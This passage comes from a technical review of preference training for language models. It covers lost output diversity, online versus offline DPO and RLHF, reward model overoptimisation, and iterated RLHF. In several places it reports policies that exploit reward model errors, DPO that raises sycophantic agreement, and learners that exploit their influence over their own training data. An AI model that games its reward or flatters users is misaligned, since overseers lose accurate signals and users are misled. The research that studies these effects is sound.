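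In creative work, by contrast, users may want several good options. The judge almost always preferred the Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's, but the effective number of distinct stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. This is an improvement for a reader who wants one story, but may not be for a writer looking for ideas. On questions of opinion, a model that repeats the most popular view can also mislead users about how much people disagree.

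Narrowing can also limit later training, because reinforcement learning can reward a solution only if the policy samples it. If a policy finds the correct approach 5% of the time, 16 attempts have a 56% chance of including it. If the rate falls to 0.1%, the chance is under 2%.

*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) compared SFT and reinforcement learning on maths problems, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Both reduced the variety of answers, but reinforcement learning reduced it much more. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate for single attempts but lowered it over many attempts, and it left more problems completely unsolved than SFT did. However, the SFT model had learned from outside solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

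### Ways to keep more variety

Developers can change which pairs the policy trains on. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) takes a pool of responses to each prompt and picks the most unusual one above a reward threshold as the chosen response, and the least unusual one below a reward threshold as the rejected response.

Suppose a model writes ten metaphors for time. Most are about rivers, and the best of these scores 0.95. A metaphor about a glacier scores 0.80, a weak river metaphor scores 0.30, and a garbled but original one scores 0.20. Pairing the highest score with the lowest would favour the best river metaphor over the garbled one. With a threshold of 0.7, diverse preference optimisation would instead favour the glacier metaphor over the weak river one. It then uses the same optimiser as DPO, so it could work with a fixed dataset, but only if the dataset has several responses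 per prompt.

Another option is to change the penalty. The KL divergence is the sum of two parts, one that penalises low entropy and one that penalises text the reference model finds unlikely. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a proposal by Slocum and colleagues to separate them. If the weights are $a$ for entropy and $b$ for the reference model, the best policy becomes

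$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{b/a} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{a}\right).$$

In the ordinary objective, both weights equal $\beta$. A larger $a$ reduces the effect of small reward differences and can offset typicality bias. But if $a$ is too large, the policy will also give more probability to nonsense that correctly has low probability under the reference model.

For online training, *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds an incentive for novelty. These are the reported average gains in output diversity over standard RLHF:

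| Model | Reddit summaries | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 16.7% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 6.2% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18.3% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.4% | 14.3% |

Prompting takes much less compute. Verbalized sampling asks the model for several answers and their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. Zhang and colleagues argue that a narrowed model will respond with a typical set of jokes, which is more varied than one typical joke repeated five times. In creative writing, *Verbalized Sampling* reports 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one answer at a time.

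Most of the method's benefit could come from asking for a list, which lets the model use its earlier answers as context, rather than from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request to list answers to simple questions. With up to 50 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 89.8% of the possible answers, and a version that also asked for probabilities covered 84.3%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 88.6% and 89.8%.

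Other prompts have less certain effects. Schaeffer and colleagues used five new prompts to ask models for metaphors, including one that told them to act as a poet who avoids clichés. Variety rose sharply when measured with embeddings. With the two strongest prompts, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which wasn't statistically significant, and the study didn't establish whether the metaphors were any good.

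Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone, but their test was narrower. They made the Think models answer without reasoning first, which lowered accuracy on hard tasks and left variety almost unchanged. They didn't ask the models for several different answers.

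## Does training on the model's own responses do better?

In most direct comparisons, a policy trained on responses it has just generated beats one trained on a fixed set of preference pairs, even when both depend on the same recorded preferences. The gain ranges from zero to about 30 points of win rate, depending on the task and the judge, and researchers disagree about its cause.

Many comparisons can't settle the disagreement because they change several things at once. Xu and colleagues found that PPO outperformed DPO on standard benchmarks, but PPO uses a different loss, has a separate reward model, and trains on responses the model generates during training. Any of these three differences could explain the result.

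### Keeping the loss and the preferences the same

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the squared IPO loss for both kinds of training and started both from the same preferences:

1. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on people's judgements, then used it to relabel the whole dataset. It stood in for human raters from then on.
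2. For offline training, a 770-million-parameter policy learned directly from the relabelled pairs.
3. For online training, a second 770-million-parameter model learned to predict preferences from the same relabelled pairs. It then judged pairs of responses that the policy wrote during training.
4. The golden model compared each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed, strong policy.

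They ran this on four datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness, and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

The design gives online training no obvious advantage. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that tries something new receives the true reward. Here, a small model trained on the same pairs as the offline policy only estimated the reward for the online policy's new responses.

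Tang and colleagues compared online and offline policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, because a method can look better just by moving the policy further from that model. For both, the win rate rose and then fell as divergence increased. At the same divergence, the online policies generally did better, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. The gap was larger on the summary and helpfulness datasets than on the other two.

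Offline training had more chances to find a good setting because it could use any of several learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths, while online training used a single configuration, which earlier work had tuned extensively for summaries. But Tang and colleagues didn't equalise the amount of computation, and online training needs extra computation to generate text and run another model.

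### Five explanations for the gap

Seeing a wider range of responses doesn't seem to be enough to explain why the online policy did better. To test this explanation, Tang and colleagues saved every labelled pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them. Using the pairs in their original order repeats the online run. When they shuffled the pairs, the new policy usually did little better than one trained on the original dataset, even though it had seen the same data as the online policy.

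Shuffling changes when the policy trains on each pair. At step 10, it might train on a pair from step 3,000, whose responses it would almost never write yet. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the responses can be slightly out of date.

The exception was Chatbot Arena, where the shuffled pairs brought offline training much closer to online training. Developers couldn't use this method to avoid online training, though, because they would need to complete an online run to get the pairs.

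Another possibility is that the original responses weren't good enough. Tang and colleagues used a policy that had finished online training to generate both responses to every prompt, then labeled the pairs with the golden model. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting policy only slightly.

They say this conflicts with the theory behind IPO, which they take to predict an improvement on the policy that wrote the data. The theory doesn't guarantee that improvement, because IPO's objective also has a KL penalty. Suppose the SFT model beats the strong policy 10% of the time. Copying the strong policy would raise the win rate to 50%, but with $\beta = 0.1$, that gain of 0.4 offsets the penalty on only 4 nats of divergence. If the strong policy is more than 4 nats from the SFT model, staying with the SFT model scores higher on the objective than copying the strong policy.

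The third explanation is that online training may benefit from more accurate rankings, because a separate preference model ranks pairs better than a policy of the same size does. Tang and colleagues confirmed this difference in accuracy, but they found that a policy's ranking accuracy had little to do with the quality of its responses. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly but wrote worse responses than online policies, which ranked fewer than half correctly.

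Online training does not optimize the policy to rank the recorded pairs. As the policy moves towards new text, both recorded responses can become unlikely, and nothing controls which one's probability falls further. No policy ranked pairs significantly better than chance, even when the pairs were its own fresh responses.

The fourth explanation is that the gap comes from losses that lower the probability of rejected responses. Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with ordinary supervised training on the better response in each pair. Online training still did better on two of three datasets, and there was little difference on Chatbot Arena. But with this loss, training on shuffled online data did about as well as online training. The order of the pairs therefore seems to matter most when training also lowers the probability of rejected responses.

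Larger policies didn't remove the gap either. Increasing policy size from 770 million to 11 billion parameters brought offline training on shuffled online data much closer to online training on two of three tasks. Offline training on the original pairs narrowed the gap more slowly, and the trend doesn't show whether it would ever close it.

### Which fixed pairs work best?

Tang and colleagues also built datasets from different stages of online training, to find out which properties help an offline policy:

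| First response | Second response | Result of offline training |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Original dataset | Hard to beat |
| SFT model | Online policy at step 800 | Similar to the original; the better one depends on the task |
| Online policy at step 800 | Online policy at step 4,000 | Worse than with a response from the SFT model |
| Online policy at step 4,000 | Online policy at step 4,000 | Little better than the SFT model |

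It helped to have at least one response from close to the starting policy, but a larger difference between the two responses did not help by itself. The original dataset counts as close because the SFT model had trained on both responses in every pair. The experiment is therefore better evidence that distant responses do harm than that sampling from the SFT model can improve on an ordinary dataset.

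All these policies were small, and a model generated the preferences that stood in for human ones. Tang and colleagues also tested on prompts from the training data, so their results don't show which method generalises better to new prompts.

### Asking another language model to judge

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used human raters in an earlier comparison of online and offline training, *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. At each step of online training, the policy writes two responses, another language model picks the better one, and DPO, IPO or SLiC updates the policy on that pair. Averaged over the three losses, the raters preferred the online version to the offline version about 66% of the time.

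Raters also compared Reddit summaries from four models: online DPO, an SFT model, and two policies trained by reinforcement learning, one using human feedback and one using AI feedback. They chose online DPO's summary 58% of the time, while random choice would give 25%.

Guo and colleagues distinguish two shifts that can occur in offline training between the dataset's responses and the policy's own. One exists before training begins, because another model wrote the responses, and the other grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Fine-tuning the policy on the dataset before preference training, as the original DPO paper did, reduces only the initial shift.

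Unlike a reward model trained on fixed pairs, a general language model used as the judge may add information that the preference dataset lacks. The 66% figure could therefore partly reflect the benefit of that information.

The judge's instructions are easy to change. When Guo and colleagues told the judge to prefer shorter responses, average length fell from about 120 to 40, and quality was still better than the SFT model's. With a fixed dataset, someone would have to relabel the pairs, which might not include enough short responses.

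### When the best answers are rare

Fresh responses from the policy should matter more when it has to change a lot. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, using tasks where they could decide which answers were best.

In one task, the shortest response is best. The starting model rarely writes very short responses, so training has to move the policy far from its usual behaviour. In a second task, the best response has the average length in the dataset, 203 tokens, which the starting model often produces. A third task rewards short responses, but its preference data is unlike the starting model's output because 95% of the responses are cut to random, mostly short lengths.

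One experiment varied how old the training responses were while keeping every update at 64 responses. The policy generated between 64 and 256 responses at a time. When it generated 64, every update used new responses. When it generated 256, it made four updates before generating more, so the fourth update used responses written three updates earlier.

With PPO, training on fresher responses led to faster progress on both tasks that rewarded short answers, especially when the preference data were skewed. It made little difference on the average-length task. Simpler reinforcement learning methods showed broadly the same pattern. Fresher responses also led to higher rewards in a more realistic test with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and simulated human preferences.

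Reusing responses was less harmful. PPO did about as well with eight updates per batch as with one, probably because it limits the influence of responses that have become too unlike the current policy's. For a method that imitates the best of several responses, two updates per batch worked better than one, but many more hurt performance.

Tajwar and colleagues also studied the "negative gradient", the part of a loss that makes responses less likely. Unlike supervised training on chosen responses, DPO has one. Offline DPO beat supervised training where good answers were rare and roughly matched it where they were common. On the short-answer tasks, DPO on fresh responses did better than PPO or offline DPO. Making bad responses less likely and sampling new responses therefore seem to help in different ways.

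Their explanation compares two ways of moving a distribution $p$ towards a target $q$. Supervised training on examples from the target minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, while training on the policy's own samples minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$. If every option has its own logit, one small step of size $\eta$ changes the logit of option $x$ by

$$\eta\,\big(q(x) - p(x)\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \eta\, p(x)\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\right],$$

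respectively. Suppose A and B are equally good and C is bad:

| Option | Current probability | Target probability | Supervised push | Push from own samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | +0.30 | +0.25 |
| B | 1% | 40% | +0.39 | +0.05 |
| C | 89% | 20% | −0.69 | −0.30 |

Supervised training pushes hardest towards B, which is furthest below its target. Training on the policy's own samples favours A, because the policy rarely generates B. The policy can then settle quickly on one good answer, but this may also contribute to the loss of variety covered in the last section. In this simple case, both methods would reach the target if training continued long enough.

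### How fresh do the responses have to be?

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested a larger and newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They varied the number of updates $s$ between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. Training is fully online when $s = 1$, and offline when the starting model generates all the responses before training begins. They call the settings in between "semi-online".

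Every run on a given task used the same kind of scoring. For maths problems, a program checked the final answer against a known one. For chat, an existing reward model scored the responses, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones for each prompt. The experiments also included group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses per prompt and favours those with above-average rewards.

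| Method | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
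| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The maths scores are percentages of correct answers, and the AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates. (Math500 and NuminaMath are sets of maths problems, and Arena-Hard tests difficult chat requests.)

Offline DPO achieved more than half of online DPO's improvement on Math500, and refreshing the responses every 100 updates was enough to achieve the rest. This is consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling does no harm.

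Chat needed more frequent refreshes. Its training set had only 1,000 prompts, so the policy went through all of them every 32 updates, and refreshing every 100 updates made training too unstable. Online DPO's advantage also varied by test, from 30 points on AlpacaEval with the GPT-4 judge to 12 on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o.

The starting model wrote the offline responses, so this experiment removes the initial shift. The offline policy still fell behind, so responses that match the policy at the start are not always enough. However, Lanchantin and colleagues sometimes updated DPO's reference model along with the generator. A moving reference lets the policy move further from its starting point, which could explain part of the gap.

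In the online and semi-online maths runs, the chosen responses did not become substantially less likely, and adding a supervised term to keep them likely brought no benefit. In offline DPO, by contrast, likelihood displacement is common. Clearer preference pairs may explain part of this difference, since a program that separates correct from incorrect answers produces clearer pairs than most human preference datasets contain.

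### Is a judge easier to learn than a writer?

If a reward model learns only from the recorded pairs, its scores for new responses can't add any information about what people want. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why using a reward model should then help at all.

Under ideal conditions, training on the model's own responses provably does no better. If the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same rewards, and training finds the exact optimum, RLHF and DPO produce the same policy. This holds even when there are few preference pairs and they cover the possible responses poorly.

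In practice, Swamy and colleagues found a difference between the two methods when they trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries, using DPO for both. The reward model started from the same SFT model as the policy and learned from the same preference pairs. For the online method, a policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model picked the best and worst, and the researchers trained on those with DPO. When training started from the SFT model, this method beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate, with GPT-4o as the judge. The gap hardly changed as they reduced the amount of preference data.

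They then tried to rule out other explanations:

- **More training.** The online and offline policies took the same number of updates from the SFT model, so this can't explain the gap.
- **Easier optimisation.** Redundant examples can make a problem easier to solve, as extra numbers do in a Sudoku. But nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely improved the win rate.
- **More varied data for the reward model.** When all the preference pairs came from the SFT model, a further round with the reward model still improved the offline DPO policy.
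- **Better regularisation.** Adding a KL penalty to DPO narrows the gap to online methods without closing it, as in Song and colleagues' experiments.

Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Similarly, you can judge a route through a maze by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to find one you need to know which way to turn at each junction. A neural network may learn the simpler rule for judging from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best according to some simple judge, while DPO searches among all policies.

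In support, they found that reward models much smaller than the policy chose the best of many summaries about as well as larger ones did. They also predicted that the online advantage would disappear if judging were no easier than writing, and tested this in two ways. When the summaries had to be two words long, another round of training with the reward model raised the win rate by only about one percentage point. When the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares in order with a human-written one, the extra round did not improve results.

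Both results fit the prediction, but each could have another explanation. There are far fewer sensible two-word summaries than long ones, so a preference dataset covers them much better. If online training helps because offline data lacks coverage, its advantage would also be smaller for two-word summaries. A reward model would need the human-written summary to predict ROUGE-L accurately, but it isn't given that summary. Its scores might therefore be unreliable, which would hurt any online method.

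In Razin, Lin and colleagues' experiment with routes through graphs, the DPO policy learned to recognise valid routes but not to write them. This also complicates the account, though it fits the broader claim that fitting preference pairs and learning to write good responses are different tasks.

### Where the explanations conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of "online" and "offline":

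| Study | Offline policy trains on | Online policy trains on | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Recorded pairs | The current policy's responses | Labels come from a smaller judge trained on the recorded pairs |
| Guo and colleagues | Recorded pairs | The current policy's responses | The judge may know more than the dataset contains |
| Swamy and colleagues | Recorded pairs | Responses from the policy at the start of a round | Labels come from a reward model trained on the recorded pairs |
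| Lanchantin and colleagues | Responses from the starting policy | The same, with regular refreshes | The reference model may also change |

Swamy and colleagues' "online" training is close to what Lanchantin and colleagues call "offline", since the policy writes its responses at the start and a separate judge labels them. The results are compatible, because Swamy and colleagues found that replacing recorded pairs with the policy's own responses helped, and Lanchantin and colleagues found that refreshing those responses helped further. An easily learned judge can explain the first gain but can't fully explain the second, because both of Lanchantin and colleagues' policies had access to the same judge.

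Tang and colleagues' experiment with shuffled data shows that a wide range of responses isn't enough. It doesn't refute Song and colleagues' theorem, in which DPO's problem is the responses that its data leave out. Tang and colleagues count the shuffled data as evidence that coverage isn't the explanation, but coverage depends on which policy's responses the data need to represent. The shuffled data covered what the online policy wrote during its own training. A second policy, learning from the same pairs in a different order, could drift towards responses that the first one never wrote, and no pair in the data would correct it.

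Fresh responses can still be useful despite Swamy and colleagues' point about information. A reward model may already score a certain response as bad, but DPO on recorded pairs never uses that score. Sampling from the policy is a practical way to find the responses whose scores matter.

Fresh rejected responses are probably also part of the explanation. Suppose a policy begins 30% of its answers with empty praise for the question, which raters dislike. If another model wrote the responses in the dataset and never did this, no pair in the dataset will discourage it. When the policy writes both responses itself, there is a 42% chance that exactly one contains the praise, so the judge can prefer the other. Once the rate falls to 1%, only about 2% of pairs differ in this way, and training mostly corrects other faults.

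This would also explain why the order of the pairs mattered less for Tang and colleagues' supervised loss, which has no rejected responses whose probability it must lower. Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect is another reason to prefer rejected responses freshly sampled from the model. But a model's own responses can be too similar to each other, as they were in Razin, Malladi and colleagues' refusal experiment.

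### What open models do now

Developers of open models often use offline DPO followed by online reinforcement learning, as Olmo 3's did. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Olmo 3's predecessor, OLMo 2, was trained with DPO on responses from both its own SFT checkpoints and a dozen external models, including GPT-4o and versions of Gemma, Mistral and Qwen.

Olmo 3's developers first tried to update this dataset with responses from better models, but *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that this brought no improvement. A clear difference in quality between the two responses turned out to be critical. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the resulting dataset:

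- 125,000 pairs with a chosen response from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a rejected one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version. The method assumes that the larger model's answer is better.
- 125,000 pairs that a GPT model judged, also designed to contain a clear difference in quality.
- 10,000 pairs from conversations with several turns.

With the assumption about model size, labeling takes almost no work. The two main types of pair improved different abilities, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

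This seems to contradict Tang and colleagues, who found that contrast alone didn't help and that responses should come from a policy close to the starting one. But their contrasting responses came from different stages of a single training run, while Olmo 3's came from models with very different abilities. The larger Qwen model's responses could also include examples of skills that Olmo 3 lacked. Tajwar and colleagues saw something similar when they trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, whose pairs often contain answers from models of different ability. The chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. When they trained a smaller model on pairs of its own responses, both became less likely. Because the two experiments also used different models, the contrast between responses may not fully explain the difference in results.

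Making one model's output the standard can also teach unintended behavior. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, DPO more than doubled the rate of sycophantic agreement, which means agreeing with users even when they are wrong. Training on only the GPT-judged pairs led to less sycophancy than training on only the pairs from the two Qwen models. Later reinforcement learning did not remove the sycophancy, so online training doesn't automatically correct habits from an earlier offline stage, especially if its rewards don't measure them.

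The offline stage can also make later online training easier. *Olmo 3* reports that the unfiltered preference pairs had a length bias, and that the two responses differed by more than 500 tokens in at least a fifth of the pairs. Reinforcement learning progressed more reliably when it started from a DPO policy trained with length controlled.

### The case for a fixed dataset

Offline training is simpler and takes less compute. With offline DPO, a developer can calculate the reference model's probabilities for each recorded response once and reuse them, and doesn't need to generate text or run a judge during training. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 H200 GPUs to train their 8-billion-parameter policy and at least eight more to generate responses. Semi-online training still requires generating responses, but it reduces the time spent waiting for them because a developer can generate all the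 responses for the next $s$ updates in parallel.

Fixed pairs also allow people to do the judging. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiment, 1,500 updates covered about 47,000 prompts, counting repeats. A person who spent a minute comparing two responses to each prompt would have needed nearly 800 hours. With fully online training, every update would also have had to wait for its labels. Guo and colleagues considered human labelling during online training prohibitively expensive, so they used a language model as the judge. Where careful or expert human judgement matters, a smaller fixed dataset may be better than a constant supply of labels from an unreliable judge.

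A fixed dataset is easier to inspect and share than data generated during an online run. Other researchers can look for wrong labels, remove pairs likely to cause displacement, and compare two losses on the same examples. In an online run, the policy's output determines its next training data, so a small change early on can affect everything that follows. Exact repetition is hard even offline. When Tang and colleagues replayed the data from an online run, losing one or two batches made the learning curves diverge drastically. Even with identical data, small numerical differences in the hardware led to visibly different losses by the end, although the final policies performed about equally well.

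Stability is a weaker argument for offline training than it may appear. Offline DPO avoids feedback between the policy and its data, but the model's quality can peak early and then fall. Lanchantin and colleagues also found that DPO training frequently diverged and needed careful optimiser tuning, so some of the instability comes from DPO itself.

Offline training is most attractive when the starting model already writes good answers often, or when a stronger model can supply answers that the starting model would never find alone. In the first case, Tajwar and colleagues found little benefit from fresher responses. In the second, sampling from the model being trained won't produce the missing answers, however often developers refresh the data. When the model can already produce some good answers but still needs to improve a lot, Lanchantin and colleagues got most of the benefit of online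 training by refreshing the preference pairs every few updates.

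## What goes wrong when the training data come from the model itself?

Training on a model's own responses replaces one kind of distribution shift with others. If the reward model stays fixed, the policy moves towards responses that the reward model was not trained to score. If developers keep retraining the reward model on the policy's responses, what it can learn depends on which responses the policy tends to produce. When models train on text from earlier models, rare material can disappear over several generations, although filtering the text with a judge changes this process.

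### When the reward model stays fixed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the classic measurement of the first problem. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. They then used the gold model's scores to check whether the responses had really improved.

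As a policy moved away from its starting point, its proxy score kept climbing, but its gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold scores for reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling:

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d).$$

Rafailov and colleagues later fitted the first curve to DPO's win rates. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$, the gold score under reinforcement learning peaks at about 3.1 when $d$ is 10.3. It falls to 2.0 when $d$ reaches 20, and beyond 28 the policy scores below the model it started from. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then checked it with 60,000 and found that it predicted the new scores well.

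They suggest that two kinds of error shape the curves. One is random noise in the proxy's scores. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, a response that scores two points above average is typically only one point better than average. This makes optimisation less efficient, but if the noise is well behaved, the gold score would still keep rising. The other is the proxy's failure on unfamiliar text, reflected in $b$, which they think explains most of the fall in the gold score. For example, a proxy that has learned to favour longer answers will keep giving them higher scores even when the extra text no longer helps.

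Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so they withstood more optimisation. More preference data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy started with better responses, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

Gao and colleagues studied GPT-3 models in one instruction-following setting, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate their reward model. The formulas also have no separate term for the amount of preference data, which affected $a$ and $b$ less regularly than the proxy's size did. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) therefore develops a theory with separate budgets for the policy's divergence and the preference data.

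### A small judge and unfamiliar responses

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) mainly studies offline training, but one of its experiments shows how badly online training can go with a poor judge. In the offline method, a small language model learns from human labels on part of a dataset and then labels the rest. The pairs it labels more confidently get more weight in training. Larger policies trained on these pairs often did better than policies trained on human labels.

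Afzali and colleagues then used the same kind of judge online. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy wrote new pairs of responses during training, and a 0.5-billion-parameter judge labelled them. They also ran online DPO with a publicly available reward model of about the same size. This is how often another reward model scored the trained policy's response above the SFT model's:

| Judge during online training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
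|---|---|---|
| Public reward model | 85.3% | 66.9% |
| Small judge, pairs weighted by confidence | 55.1% | 46.2% |
| Small judge, no weighting | 56.3% | 44.1% |

On TL;DR, both policies trained with the small judge scored below 50%, so they were worse than the SFT model by this measure.

Afzali and colleagues report that the weighted method did better offline, at 61.3% and 56.6%, but those figures match their earlier results for a different policy, OPT-13B. Their earlier offline results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy were 73.3% and 62.7%, which would make the drop online even larger.

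Afzali and colleagues looked for the cause by converting responses into embeddings with BERT, an older language model, and plotting them in two dimensions. The policy's new responses occupied a different region from both the chosen and the rejected responses in the offline dataset. They conclude that the judge had to compare text unlike its training data, and that developers would need to keep updating the judge for this approach to work online.

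The plot is indirect evidence, because it shows that the text changed but not how often the judge ranked the new text wrongly. The judge was also weak from the start, agreeing with human labels on only about 63% of unseen HH-RLHF pairs. The public reward model was also frozen during training and gave good results, so freezing a judge doesn't always cause failure. Tang and colleagues' online policies even beat offline ones with a frozen judge trained on the same recorded pairs. But that judge learned from a full dataset labeled consistently by a single model, whereas Afzali and colleagues' judge learned from part of a dataset with noisier human labels.

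### When the policy supplies the reward model's data

The natural remedy for an outdated reward model is to collect judgements on the policy's new responses and retrain it. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If the policy travels a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k).$$

With the same constants as before and $d = 20$, one reward model gives a gold score of 2.0, while four in succession give 10.3. The formula can't hold for very large $k$, because the predicted score would grow without limit, and Gao and colleagues expect it to break down. It also assumes that every new reward model is as reliable around its starting policy as the first one was, which may not be true when the data come from the policy itself.

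*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distribution shift" for changes that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. Its main example is a news recommender whose choices drive some readers away and change what the others want to read. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a collision warning helps a driver avoid the predicted crash.

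Casper and colleagues apply the idea to reward models: overrated features can crowd underrated ones out of the data before feedback corrects the scores.

Suppose a policy answers how-to questions in three styles. The true value is 1.0 for a plain answer, 0.5 for one that begins with flattery, and 1.5 for one with a worked example. The first reward model scores plain answers correctly but gives 1.5 to answers that begin with flattery and 0.5 to answers with a worked example.

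In each round, training multiplies each style's share by $\exp(r/\beta)$, with $\beta = 0.5$, and rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Raters then judge 100 new responses. For simplicity, we assume that the reward model learns a style's true value if it sees at least ten examples of it, and otherwise keeps its old score for that style.

| | Plain | Flattery | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 20% | 20% |
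| After round 1 | 49% | 45% | 6% |
| After round 2 | 73% | 24% | 3% |
| After round 3 | 88% | 11% | 1% |

Flattery more than doubles in the first round, so raters see plenty of it, the reward model learns its true value, and flattery declines. Raters see only about six worked examples, so this style, although it is the best, keeps its wrong score and almost disappears. If the scores had been right from the start, worked examples would have reached 87%.

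Overrating a feature can therefore make the error visible, but an underrated feature can disappear before anyone notices the mistake. Real reward models don't have a sharp threshold of ten examples, and they might learn the value of worked examples from similar responses. They could also fail to correct a common error if the raters share it or the network can't represent the difference.

In this example, the policy doesn't gain anything by influencing the reward model's future scores. Krueger and colleagues studied algorithms that do learn to exploit such influence. In one test, an algorithm had to predict two random numbers, and could make one easier to predict later by predicting the other less accurately. Algorithms trained in the ordinary way didn't exploit this, but they often did when an outer loop copied the most successful learners. Moving the learners between copies of the environment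 removed the effect in this test, but worked poorly in a simulated news recommender.

### "Alignment collapse" in iterated RLHF

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse RLHF in which developers repeatedly retrain the reward model on the policy's responses. By "alignment collapse" they mean that the policy exploits the reward model's errors and drifts away from what people want, in a cycle that retraining fails to stop. (Springer and colleagues use the same term for a loss of safety during ordinary fine-tuning, which has a different cause.)

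They describe training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader, because its parameters $\theta$ determine which responses raters will see. The reward model is the follower, and retraining gives it the parameters $\phi^*(\theta)$ that best fit the judgements on those responses. If $J$ is the usual RLHF objective, a change to the policy affects it in two ways:

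$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}.$$

Standard algorithms such as PPO use only the first term, which treats the reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues call the second term the parameter-steering term. It measures how the policy's responses will change the reward model and how that change will affect the policy's score.

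Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds an approximation of the missing term to each response's reward. In the simplest version, the addition is

$$-\gamma\,\big(r_\phi(x, y) - U(x, y)\big)\,\big\lVert \nabla_\phi r_\phi(x, y) \big\rVert^2,$$

where $U$ is the response's true value and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. The squared gradient measures how easily training on this response would change its score. Suppose one response scores 2.0 but is worth 1.0, while another scores 1.6 and deserves it. If $\gamma$ times the squared gradient is 0.6 for both, their corrected scores are 1.4 and 1.6, so the policy learns from the second response instead of the first.

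Nobody knows the true value in practice, so a second version, which Gauthier and colleagues call lookahead, estimates the error from the reward model's most recent update. If retraining has just lowered a response's score, the reward model had probably been overrating it.

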